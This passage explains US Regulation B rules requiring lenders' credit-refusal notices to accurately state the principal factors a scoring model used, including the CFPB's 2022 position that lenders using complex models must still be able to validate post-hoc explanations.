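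The US rules on credit refusals are the most explicit about faithfulness, because the reasons in a notice must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must also give every principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

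The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that administers the regulation, said in a 2022 circular that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty. It added that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less readable models. A lender that took this seriously would have a legal reason to follow Rudin's advice. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the accuracy requirement does not depend on the circular, because it comes from the regulation's official interpretation.

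Federal regulators can examine a lender's records and models, and an applicant who sues can ask the court to order the lender to disclose them. But an applicant who has only a notice giving "length of residence" as the reason can check how long they have lived at their address, not whether the model would have accepted them if they had lived there longer.
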